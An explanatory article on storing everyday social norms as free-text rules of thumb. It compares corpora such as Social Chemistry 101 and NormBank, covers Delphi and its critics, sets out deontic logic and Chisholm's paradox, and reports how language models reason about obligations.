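# Free-text rules of thumb as a machine-readable representation of everyday social norms

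## What a rule of thumb is and which corpora use it

In research on language technology, a rule of thumb is a short, self-contained sentence that joins a judgment to an action. Researchers collect such sentences by the hundred thousand to store everyday social norms in a form that programs can search and learn from. They start from a brief description of an event or circumstance, called a situation. For the situation "punching someone", *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule "It is unacceptable to injure a person." The judgment is "it is unacceptable" and the action is injuring a person. Another of the paper's rules is that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

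A rule can describe an action more generally than the situation does. Here punching has become injuring, so the rule also covers kicking, and a reader who never saw the original situation can still understand it. The judgment can be expressed without an adjective, as with "should not" in "People should not steal from others". Annotators, the paid workers who write and label the rules, separate the judgment from the action by hand. For example, they split "It's good to care for the elderly" into the judgment "it's good" and the action "caring for the elderly". Some rules fit this division poorly. In one worked example, the rule that the holidays are expected to be especially difficult for those who are grieving yields the action "finding the holidays difficult while grieving" and the judgment "expected", which neither praises nor blames anybody.

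Several rules often apply to a single situation. For "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal from others, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want to take revenge. Two concern the narrator and two concern the friend. A person could accept all four and still not know whether the punch was justified.

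### What people do and what they approve of

Free-text rules of thumb represent social norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) defines as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. The encyclopedia's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples that range from theft and broken promises to how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk.

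On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a shared habit rather than a social norm, because nearly everyone does it but would go on doing so if their neighbours stopped. A norm can exist even where hardly anyone visibly obeys it. Among the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, starving hunters hunted alone so that no one could expect them to share the catch, which makes sense only if the norm of sharing was still in force. A sentence such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" leaves both of Bicchieri's expectations unstated. Labels that annotators attach to a rule, such as their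 guess at how many people would agree with it, supply part of the missing information.

Psychologists make a related distinction between what people do and what people approve of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) call the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm. The two are easy to confuse because they usually coincide, so the researchers chose a case where they can differ. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched whether 139 returning visitors threw them on the ground. Sometimes the floor was clean, and sometimes the researchers had littered it with wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same either way, yet 41% of visitors littered on the dirty floor and 11% on the clean one. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front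 of the visitor, drawing attention to the floor, 54% littered on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one.

Evidence is weaker for one refinement of the theory, which predicts that a single piece of litter reduces littering by making the surrounding cleanliness conspicuous. In an amusement park, Cialdini and colleagues saw less littering on a path with one handbill on it (10%) than on a spotless path (18%), as they had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 2021 replication, which FORRT's open textbook chapter *Social Norms* describes, again found that the state of the surroundings affects littering, but also that even one piece can lead people to litter.

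People can also approve of a behaviour without practising it. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people think is noble, although far fewer join a donor registry.

Most rules of thumb record injunctive norms, since they use words of approval or disapproval such as "rude", "wrong" and "okay". They can also record descriptive norms. The writing guidelines for Social Chemistry 101 include the model answer "It's normal to be stressed out by exams", which can mean that exam stress is common, that it is nothing to be ashamed of, or both.

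It is unsettled whether people store norms as sentences. Sentence-like representations would explain how norms can be so specific, but if the sentences had to be in a language like English, infants and animals could have no norms. Some researchers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy propose instead that people hold norms as models for skilled action, or that some norms exist only in recurrent patterns of interaction. A corpus of rules does not depend on the answer, because an English sentence can describe a norm even if nobody stores the norm in that form.

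### The four corpora

Three later corpora adapted the format of Social Chemistry 101 or were designed in reaction against it. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies the format to chatbot replies instead of stories. Its annotators read a question and a chatbot's reply, then wrote rules that bear on the reply. One chatbot, asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, answered that it does so to relax. The rules for that exchange include "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs." *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) attaches rules to longer conversations in which one speaker brings up something harmful or offensive and the other tries to steer them towards better conduct.

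Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) store structured conditions in *NormBank*, whereas the other three teams store sentences. Each entry consists of a setting, a behaviour, a list of conditions and one of the labels "expected", "okay" and "unexpected". For instance, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is checking in.

| Corpus | Year | Unit annotated | Size | Source of the text | Intended use |
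|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, by Forbes and colleagues | 2020 | One-sentence situation | 292k rules, 104k situations | Situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short stories; rules from crowdworkers | Studying everyday norms and training models to write rules for new situations |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, by Ziems and colleagues | 2022 | Question and chatbot reply | 99k rules, 38k pairs | Questions from Reddit, replies from three chatbots; rules from crowdworkers | Research on the moral assumptions in chatbots' replies |
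| ProsocialDialog, by Kim and colleagues | 2022 | Conversation of several turns | 160k rules, 58k dialogues | Problematic turns mostly from the language model GPT-3, answers from crowdworkers; rules from existing data, models and crowdworkers | Teaching chatbots to respond to problematic messages |
| NormBank, by Ziems and colleagues | 2023 | Behaviour in a setting, under conditions | 155k norms, 70k situations | Settings from two existing databases, roles and behaviours largely from GPT-3, conditions from crowdworkers | General-purpose knowledge for reasoning about social situations |

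The corpus sizes are not directly comparable. Only about 260k of the 292k rules in Social Chemistry 101 are distinct, whereas the figures for the Moral Integrity Corpus and ProsocialDialog exclude duplicates. The corpora also overlap, because ProsocialDialog took some of its opening situations from Social Chemistry 101 and let annotators choose from that corpus's rules. Adding the sizes together would therefore overstate how many norms researchers have written down.

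Researchers who build these corpora often call their material "descriptive", but in a different sense from Cialdini's. Forbes and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, which collects people's judgments, rather than prescriptive ethics, which tries to establish what is right. A rule can thus be injunctive in content ("you should not") and descriptive in status (some people think that you should not). However, the same paper also equates its label for cultural pressure with "descriptive norms". In Cialdini's terms, pressure from family and community is injunctive, because it works through approval and disapproval. NormBank's labels combine the two kinds of norm. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what will very probably happen, and "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is merely improbable. Driving slightly over the speed limit on an empty motorway, which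 is forbidden but very common, seems to fit both labels.

The word "descriptive", in the sense of reporting a judgment without endorsing it, fits how these teams gathered their rules better than it fits some of the uses they have in mind. Both teams led by Ziems warn users against taking the rules as advice, and Kim and colleagues concede that the wisdom of a crowd is not the same as moral correctness. Almost everyone in these crowds lived in the United States. Yet the Moral Integrity Corpus team also plans to use its data to penalise immoral replies in training, and ProsocialDialog is meant to make chatbots push back against their users. Both uses endorse the rules in practice, because the rules then help decide what a chatbot answers.

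### Moral foundations theory

Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus both sort rules by the moral concern behind them, using categories from moral foundations theory. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed the theory to explain why moralities differ so much between cultures yet share themes. They propose that people share a few innate concerns, on which each culture builds its own virtues and prohibitions. Social Chemistry 101 uses five and illustrates each with a rule: care (it is mean to tell people that they are less attractive than someone else), fairness (it is wrong to copy answers in an exam), loyalty (it is rude for a cheerleader to boo their own team), authority (it is rude to walk away while your boss is talking to you) and sanctity, also called purity (it is disgusting to pee into a crowded public pool). The Moral Integrity Corpus adds liberty,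 which covers the rule about recreational drugs.

*Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) drew on data from 25 populations to revise the list of moral foundations, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. The corpora with foundation labels are older than this revision, so "Everyone should get the same share" and "Those who do more should get more" would both count as fairness in them, though the two rules can conflict. The original five categories also may not apply equally well across cultures. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the standard questionnaire's five-part structure did not hold up in a study of 27 countries. This matters less for labels that American annotators gave to American rules than it would for a corpus of norms from around the world.

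### How researchers score rules and models

In experiments with these corpora, a model usually either chooses a label or writes a rule. The common score for labels is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR/(P + R). If a program marks 50 rules as concerning care, 40 of them correctly, and the corpus contains 80 such rules, its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, its recall is 40/80, or 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62. A program cannot raise its F1 by marking everything or by marking only the safest cases. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels before calculating the score, so common labels affect it more than rare ones.

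BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely the wording of a model's written rule matches a rule that a person wrote for the same case. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences in the model's rule, up to four words long in BLEU-4, that also occur in the human one, with a penalty for very short output. ROUGE was designed to measure the reverse, how much of the human rule appears in the model's. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. The NormBank team therefore treats BLEU as a sign of precision and ROUGE-L as a sign of recall.

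Neither score measures meaning. "It is fine to run a blender at 5am" shares all but one word with the rule it contradicts, while "You shouldn't make noise when people are asleep" shares almost none with a rule it supports. In the Moral Integrity Corpus experiments, rules from BART, a language model from Facebook, had higher ROUGE-L scores (about 40 out of 100) than rules that a simple search copied from the most similar exchange in the training data (33). But human judges found the copied rules more relevant, rating them 3.65 out of 5. They gave BART's rules at most 2.44, hardly better than the 2.37 for rules picked at random.

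These relevance ratings are therefore the evidence to look at first. The Moral Integrity Corpus study told three workers to assume each rule was true and rate how well it applied to the reply from 1 to 5, so a high rating does not show that they agreed with the rule. Forbes and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 3, so their best model's 2.78 is a stronger result than it looks next to the Moral Integrity Corpus study's 4.03.

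Researchers check human labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement. Raw percentage agreement can overstate reliability when one label is very common, because two people who ticked it every time would agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kim and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the safety labels in ProsocialDialog, which means their annotators disagreed about half as much as expected by chance, and they call this good. The Moral Integrity Corpus also reports intraclass correlations of 0.42 to 0.72, depending on the label. These compare the variation between rules with the variation between annotators rating the same rule. Middling figures are hard to interpret for moral judgments because careless work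 and honest disagreement both lower agreement.

Researchers either fine-tuned or prompted the models in these experiments. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from the corpus, which changes its parameters. Prompting puts instructions, and perhaps a few examples, into the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning was nearly essential in 2020, when the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had a BLEU-4 score of 0.46 on Social Chemistry 101 without it and 6.53 with it. By the time of NormBank, prompting could compete with fine-tuning. Judges marked 61% of the situations from a prompted GPT-3 as correct, against 46% for the best fine-tuned model and 55% for the entries that people had written, although the fine-tuned model's conditions were more often relevant. Kim and colleagues combined the methods by fine-tuning one model to write a rule for a conversation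 and then placing that rule in another model's prompt.

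## Choosing between free text, labels and formal rules

A team that wants to store the norm about the blender does not have to store a sentence. It could store a categorical label, meaning a verdict from a fixed list, or a formula in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition:

- As a sentence: "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."
- As a label: running a blender at 5am = bad.
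- As a formula: O(¬blend / 5am), which reads "if it is 5am, it is obligatory not to run the blender".

Only the free-text sentence shows what kind of wrong this is. Rudeness is a lack of consideration for other people, and usually a minor one, whereas the label "bad" covers rudeness, cruelty and fraud. The formula turns bad manners into a breach of duty. In basic deontic logic an act is either forbidden or permitted, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one of these for rude acts, and neither seems quite right.

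None of the three includes the reason, which is presumably that the noise wakes people. An annotator could add "because it wakes the neighbours" to the sentence without changing the format, but a label has no place for a reason. A formula can include the reason as a condition, as in O(¬blend / neighbours asleep). This is arguably a better norm than the original, because it also applies at 3am and does not apply to someone without neighbours.

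Exceptions are harder to represent. The norm is defeasible, which means that it holds by default but further facts can cancel it. For example, few people would apply it to a household that is already up to catch an early flight. Neither the sentence nor the label lists the facts that would cancel the norm, and whether the formula allows for exceptions depends on the logic it is written in.

Labels are the easiest format to compare. A program can count how many of 10,000 actions two groups of people both called bad. Sentences have to be compared by meaning, which word-overlap scores such as BLEU do not capture. Formulas can be compared exactly, but only if their writers used the same symbols. A program cannot infer that running a blender makes noise unless someone adds that as a premise.

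The advantage of formal rules is that a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given premises, can establish what they require in a new case and whether two of them contradict each other. A free-text rule needs a reader to draw the conclusion, and a label implies almost nothing beyond the case it describes.

### What labels merge

Converting sentences into labels is easy, but it loses distinctions that can't be recovered, such as whether "bad" originally meant "rude" or "wrong". Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this for *TrustGPT*, a benchmark that uses Social Chemistry 101 to test chatbots. Annotators had expressed their judgments in dozens of ways, and the researchers mapped the most frequent wordings onto three labels. "Should" and "expected" became "good". "It's normal", "understandable" and "reasonable" became "okay". "It's rude", "it's wrong", "it's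 not okay" and "you shouldn't" all became "bad". A rule that it's rude to run a blender at 5am would therefore get the same label as a rule against saying racist things, which the paper gives as an example of "bad".

The other two labels merge different judgments just as much. "Good" covers "you should", which can state a duty, "it's good", which can praise something nobody has to do, and "expected", which may express no approval at all. Under this mapping, the rule that the holidays are expected to be difficult for grieving people would mean that it is "good" to find them difficult.

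Huang and colleagues used the labels to compare eight chatbots. Each chatbot judged 500 actions, of which people had labelled 200 good, 200 wrong and 100 okay. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since some people think it is wrong to be mad at your family for being inappropriate and others think it is okay. The researchers therefore defined a "soft accuracy", which also counts "okay" as correct for any action labelled good or wrong. But a chatbot that answered "okay" every time, even about racist remarks, would have an ordinary accuracy of 20% and a soft accuracy of 100%. (The paper's formula for soft accuracy differs from its description and instead counts any answer as correct when the human label is "okay", which would give a chatbot that always answered "good" a score of 60%.) One verdict per action is too little information to separate reasonable disagreement from error.

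### Delphi and its critics

Researchers have also trained models to return verdicts on new cases. The most prominent is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the system. A user types in an action or a question, and Delphi answers with a short judgment such as "it's rude" or "no, women can be scientists". The wording is freer than a three-way label, but the user still sees only a verdict and not a rule that would explain it.

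Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank (a different resource from NormBank), which contains 1.7 million judgments from several existing corpora. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later account by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), reports that about 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry 101. The team used templates to convert the corpora into questions and answers. On examples held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the annotators' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 without examples in its prompt.

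Delphi can adjust its verdicts to context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It is less reliable when a circumstance should make no difference. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes its makers as saying that it struggles with illegal acts and that being in a hurry, for example, should never make it acceptable to run a red light. Its verdicts are also inconsistent. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as "reasonable", spending $15,000 or $15 million as "okay", and spending $15 billion as "wasteful". Visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

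Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model of this kind would be unsafe however accurate it was, and that such failures are not the main problem. Delphi's makers presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people think. The paper's central argument is that a moral judgment ranks ways the world could be, so a system that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. The first version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), called Delphi an inconsistent model of normative ethics. The 2022 version extends this criticism to any model built for the task.

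Talat and colleagues also object to treating an average of opinions as a system of ethics. They argue that the model will at best reproduce what one population thought at one time, whereas ethical views develop through argument and dissent. And a model cannot be held accountable for its verdicts, so automating them cuts off debate without making anyone responsible.

Their remaining objections concern the data. A few words stand in for a whole situation and can be ambiguous. For example, in "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. The verdicts also mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi says "it's bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but not immoral. It gives the same verdict, "you shouldn't", for a Mormon drinking coffee and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, although the first concerns religion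 and the second concerns health.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) defend the approach on several of these points. They deliberately include etiquette alongside morality, citing psychologists who find no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. This is a fair defence of treating rudeness as a moral matter, but it does not cover the soy milk example, which breaks no convention either. They prefer training a machine on examples to programming principles into it because abstract rules that conflict in a particular case are hard for machines to apply, and because a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

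Jiang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls to defend averaging opinions. In 1951 Rawls proposed finding people's underlying moral principles by studying their judgments of many cases. He later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. Jiang and colleagues agree, and concede that a model trained on a crowd's judgments inherits the crowd's prejudices, that their annotators were mostly educated white Americans, and that Delphi supplies only the bottom-up half of Rawls's method, which starts from cases. They recommend adding top-down constraints.

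Delphi's developers concede less on whether it is prescriptive. They say that they release the judgments without endorsing them, but they still call the data a "textbook" and argue that AI systems need explicit moral teaching from such textbooks. Talat and colleagues had already objected to that word because a model that only describes opinions does not need a textbook. The critics seem right on this point, and the 92.8% figure does not count against them because it measures agreement with annotators, not whether the annotators were right.

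Part of the problem, however, comes from the format and would be easy to reduce. "Most of the American annotators would call this rude" describes an opinion, whereas "it's rude" asserts one. A rule of thumb helps somewhat more because, unlike with a bare verdict, users can see a reason and dispute it. A user who reads "It is rude to wake people up" can reply that nobody is asleep.

### What follows from an obligation

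Deontic logic starts from a single operator, O, for "it is obligatory that". An act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden, so Pφ ("φ is permitted") is short for ¬O¬φ. The system KD interprets these symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, and Oφ is true if φ holds in every acceptable world.

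KD is named after two axioms. Axiom K is O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ), which means that if it is obligatory that ψ holds whenever φ does, and φ is obligatory, then ψ is obligatory. Axiom D is Oφ → Pφ, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. D is equivalent to assuming that at least one world is acceptable. It also rules out conflicting duties, because if φ is obligatory, D implies that ¬φ is not. People's norms do conflict, so a prover that uses KD will report their dilemmas as contradictions.

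With these axioms, a program that knows O¬blend (it is obligatory not to run the blender) can derive that leaving the blender off is permitted and that running it is not. First-order logic, the general-purpose logic of "and", "if", "all" and "some", has no built-in meaning for "obligatory", so someone would have to add the link to permission by hand.

KD's inferences do not always match ordinary reasoning, as two classic examples in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) show. In KD, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. This is Ross's paradox. But "You may eat an apple or a banana" does not imply in KD that you may eat an apple, although anyone offered the choice would assume so. A program that converted a corpus of rules into KD would produce unlimited conclusions of the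 first kind and miss those of the second.

### Chisholm's paradox and conditional obligation

KD has a more serious difficulty with norms about what to do after breaking a norm. Such norms are common in everyday life, where people are supposed to apologise, replace the broken cup or explain why they are late. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and in 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that they lead to a paradox. Take the advice "Do not run the blender at 5am; if you do, apologise." Suppose also that you should not apologise if you have kept quiet, since knocking on the neighbours' door for no reason would only disturb them. Then you run the blender. With b for running it and a for apologising, a natural translation is:

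1. You ought not to run it: O¬b.
2. It ought to be that if you do not run it, you do not apologise: O(¬b → ¬a).
3. If you run it, you ought to apologise: b → Oa.
4. You run it: b.

Statements 1 and 2 imply O¬a by axiom K, so you ought not to apologise. Statements 3 and 4 imply Oa, so you ought to apologise. Axiom D rules out both being true. Yet the four statements are consistent in English and describe an everyday situation.

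Rewriting the statements does not help. If statement 3 becomes O(b → a), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula follows from statement 1 alone. The blender is off in every acceptable world, so any claim about acceptable worlds where it is on is true, including "If you run it, you ought to run it twice." If statement 2 becomes ¬b → O¬a instead, it follows from statement 4, which makes its "if" part false. Either way, one of the statements becomes redundant, although in English each adds something.

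This problem arises because KD divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once you have switched on the blender, you are in an unacceptable world, and KD does not rank better ways of behaving there above worse ones. Logicians therefore introduced conditional obligation, written O(ψ/φ), and a ranking of worlds from best to worst. O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in the best of the worlds where φ does. In the best world, you leave the blender off and do not apologise. In the next best, you run it and apologise. In a worse one, you run it and say nothing. Under this ranking, you ought not to run the blender, you ought to apologise if you do, and you ought not to apologise if you don't, and these obligations do not contradict each other.

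The ranking also allows exceptions, though somebody still has to supply them. O(¬blend / 5am) is compatible with permission to blend at 5am if everybody is awake, because the best worlds in which it is 5am need not include any in which everybody is awake. NormBank is a middle option that stores such conditions in a structured form but without deontic operators.

Conditional obligation leaves one problem open. Once you have run the blender, you presumably ought, unconditionally, to apologise. Deriving this from O(a/b) and b is called factual detachment. But there are two other norms: you ought not to run the blender, and if you don't run it, you ought not to apologise. A similar step leads from these to the conclusion that you ought not to apologise, so allowing both steps brings the contradiction back. A later system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoids this by using separate operators for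 what ideally ought to happen and what ought to happen now that someone has broken the norm.

### Translating sentences into logic

Nobody is likely to write formulas for 292k rules by hand, but language models can translate sentences into logic. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested how much the choice of logic matters. They assembled 103 short arguments, 47 about medical ethics and the rest about simpler forms of reasoning. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect them. In one, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises, which look much like rules of thumb, are that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment.

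A language model translated each argument into formulas, and the theorem prover Isabelle tried to derive the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the step that had failed and revised its explanation, up to three times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the translator, the success rate was 77.67% in KD and 39.81% in first-order logic. Of the two logics with conditional obligation, Carmo and Jones's reached 74.76% and the one based on a ranking of worlds reached 51.46%. KD also had the highest success rate with the second model, from DeepSeek.

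A likely reason KD led despite Chisholm's paradox is that its formulas are simpler, since the models made more syntax errors in the conditional logics. But first-order logic was best for common-sense reasoning, and only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid explanation for the feverish patient. In that logic, GPT-4o could write each moral reason as a conditional obligation and then state which one takes precedence. In KD, it had to represent "the refusal is a reason not to treat" as a single symbol with no internal structure, so nothing connected the reason to the duty.

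These rates measure how often the model arrived at an argument that the prover accepted, which does not guarantee a faithful translation. The model could add premises, and for the patient in KD it proposed that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the opposing reason no longer counts, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Farjami and colleagues did not check whether people would find such additions natural. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably translate better, but someone would still have to choose the logic. Encouragingly, a team building a corpus can store norms as sentences and still have a model produce formulas for the few where a proof is worth the trouble.

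### How models reason from sentences

If a team stores norms only as sentences, a language model has to draw the conclusions itself. Ozeki and colleagues tested whether models do so consistently. One inference they tested was axiom D in plain English, which goes from "It is obligatory to answer your question" to "It is permitted to answer your question". Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o accepted inferences of this form in 56.67% of cases, but it accepted the contrapositive, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", in 100%. The two forms are logically equivalent, so a model that accepts one should accept the other.

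The wording of the problems explains part of this inconsistency, because some of them expressed permission as "You can choose to". Given the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that they can choose to, on the grounds that a duty leaves no choice. Most English speakers would probably reject it too. English has several ways to express permission, with different implications, whereas the symbol P has one meaning. The inconsistency is therefore partly a fault of the test, but similar ones will occur whenever a program treats differently worded rules as interchangeable.

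GPT-4o also tended to accept Ross's inference, agreeing in 60% of cases that a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do that thing or another. In one problem, the premise was "You must pay your taxes" and the conclusion was "You must pay your taxes or evade them". Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's acceptance of the step from obligation to permission to 81.67%, and it no longer made the mistake of accepting Ross's inference. Its overall accuracy on these patterns rose from 84% to 97%, although Ozeki and colleagues warn that it may only have been matching the form of the examples.

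Without examples, GPT-4o correctly answered 94% of the problems that agreed with common sense but only 72% of those that contradicted it, such as problems with the premise that caring for your children is not obligatory. A model that reasons from another society's rules could make the same kind of mistake and draw conclusions that fit more familiar norms instead.

A single word can also lead models to misjudge how strong a norm is. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences that state no duty, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models whether the result expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as obligations before the change and 98% afterwards. These words often express no duty, as in "A picnic list should include items such as sandwiches", which is only advice.

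People react to the same words, but less strongly. When Park and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the added word raised the average human rating for everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The size of the effect depends on the question. When asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word, though some other models still showed the bias. In 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil a duty, the words had no consistent effect on models' answers about whether the duty still applied. Giving models four worked examples and an instruction to reason reduced the share of everyday sentences they classified as obligations from 88% to 28% on average.

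The rules of thumb "You shouldn't run a blender at 5am" and "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" may affect a model differently, even if two annotators meant the same thing by them. "Should" is especially ambiguous. Talat and colleagues point out that the answer to "Should I do my homework?" depends on whether "should" refers to the person's desires, their goals or the rules, and only the rules make it an ethical question. Adding separate labels to the sentence, such as one for how serious a breach would be, can reduce the ambiguity.

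### Norms that resist wording

Another objection is that many norms cannot be put into words. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state precisely, from implicit norms, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. On their theory, implicit norms guide most social behaviour, which would explain why people consistently enforce norms that they struggle to justify. If so, even a very large corpus of sentences could omit most of what people know about norms. Even the blender norm has an implicit part. Many people could say at once whether half past six on a Sunday is also too early, but few could state the rule they had used.

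A defender of free text can reply that people can put a norm into words even if they usually leave it unspoken. Forbes and colleagues said they aimed to make implicit expectations explicit. People rarely say that it is rude to run a blender at 5am, yet the sentence is easy to write and understand. This answers the objection for norms that go without saying, but not for conversational distance, where a sentence such as "It is rude to stand too close to a stranger" leaves out how close is too close.

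A free-text rule does not have to contain everything needed to apply it. A rule against standing too close to someone can leave out the distance, because a reader who already knows how close is too close can supply it. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may be able to do so too. Leibo and colleagues' theory gives some support to this view, since it models human decisions as the work of something like a language model, guided by explicit norms in its context and implicit norms stored in long-term memory. The drawback is that the rule's meaning then depends on who or what reads it, and a reader from another culture may supply a different distance.

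Labels have an advantage for norms that people cannot formulate as rules, because people can still say whether a particular case is acceptable. This is the strongest argument for Delphi's method of learning from cases. Text may be a poor way to present the cases, though. Photographs or measurements would work better for norms about how far apart people stand when talking.

For most everyday norms the sentence is the sensible format to store, because a team can derive labels and draft formulas from it later but cannot reconstruct it from a label. The other formats are better for particular jobs:

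| Job | Suitable format | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording norms in people's own terms | Sentence | Distinguishes "rude" from "wrong" and has room for reasons | One norm appears in many wordings, which models may treat differently |
| Giving users a judgment they can dispute | Sentence | States a rule that the user can question | Readers may take a reported opinion for advice |
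| Comparing groups of people or scoring many models | Label | Simple to count | Treats rudeness and racism alike, and disagreement as error |
| Capturing norms that people apply but cannot state | Labels on many example cases | Needs only a verdict on each case | Gives no reason and reproduces the annotators' prejudices |
| Storing how a norm varies with role and setting | Structured conditions, as in NormBank | Makes the context searchable | Somebody has to list the conditions |
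| Checking whether a few important rules are consistent | Formula in KD | A theorem prover can find contradictions | Treats every conflict of duties as a contradiction |
| Working out what to do after a breach | Formula with conditional obligation | Ranks better and worse responses | Models make more errors when they write the formulas |

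## Collecting rules of thumb from annotators

People find it hard to list the norms they follow, so a team collecting rules of thumb has to give its annotators something to react to. Forbes and colleagues used one-sentence situations for Social Chemistry 101, and Ziems and colleagues used chatbot replies for the Moral Integrity Corpus. The cases a team picks, the wording of its instructions and the annotators it hires all affect which norms end up in the corpus.

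### Writing rules for situations

The 104k situations in Social Chemistry 101 come from four sources. About 32k are titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people admit to things, and 30k are titles from r/amitheasshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Another 30k are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short stories about everyday life, and 12k are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Forbes and colleagues tidied the Reddit titles into phrases such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account" and ignored the r/amitheasshole votes on who was in the wrong. They picked sentences from ROCStories that were likely to mention two people.

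A worker read a situation and wrote one to five rules inspired by it, or could skip it if it was unclear or disturbing. The instructions were to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. They included examples of acceptable and unacceptable rules:

| Requirement | Situation | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a judgment and an action | Telling a husband not to buy his dream boat | "Boats are expensive" | "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" |
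| Makes sense without the situation | Being angry at a sister who skipped their criminal father's funeral | "It makes them feel bad" | Families may cut off contact with someone who commits serious crimes |
| Neither too vague nor too specific | Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday | "It's rude to be cheap"; "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" | "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" |
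| Adds a new idea | Never taking out the trash | It's irresponsible to avoid your chores, plus it's responsible to do them | It's irresponsible to avoid your chores, plus people expect you to have a clean home |

The last requirement rules out trivial inversions, which swap "irresponsible to avoid" for "responsible to do" and add no information.

Forbes and colleagues admit that the balance between vague and specific is the hardest requirement to assess, and their own examples show the difficulty. They reject "It's rude to be cheap" as too vague, but elsewhere they give the rule that it is rude to be selfish as a good example of generality, though the two look equally general. Perhaps the first fails only because it misses what is distinctive about tipping a cashier, but a worker could not easily infer that from the instructions.

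Workers had to pass a paid test with a quiz on each guideline. They then joined a trial pool, where the researchers read every rule they wrote. After the trial, the researchers made only spot checks. The 137 people who worked on the corpus wrote nearly three rules per situation, averaging ten words each.

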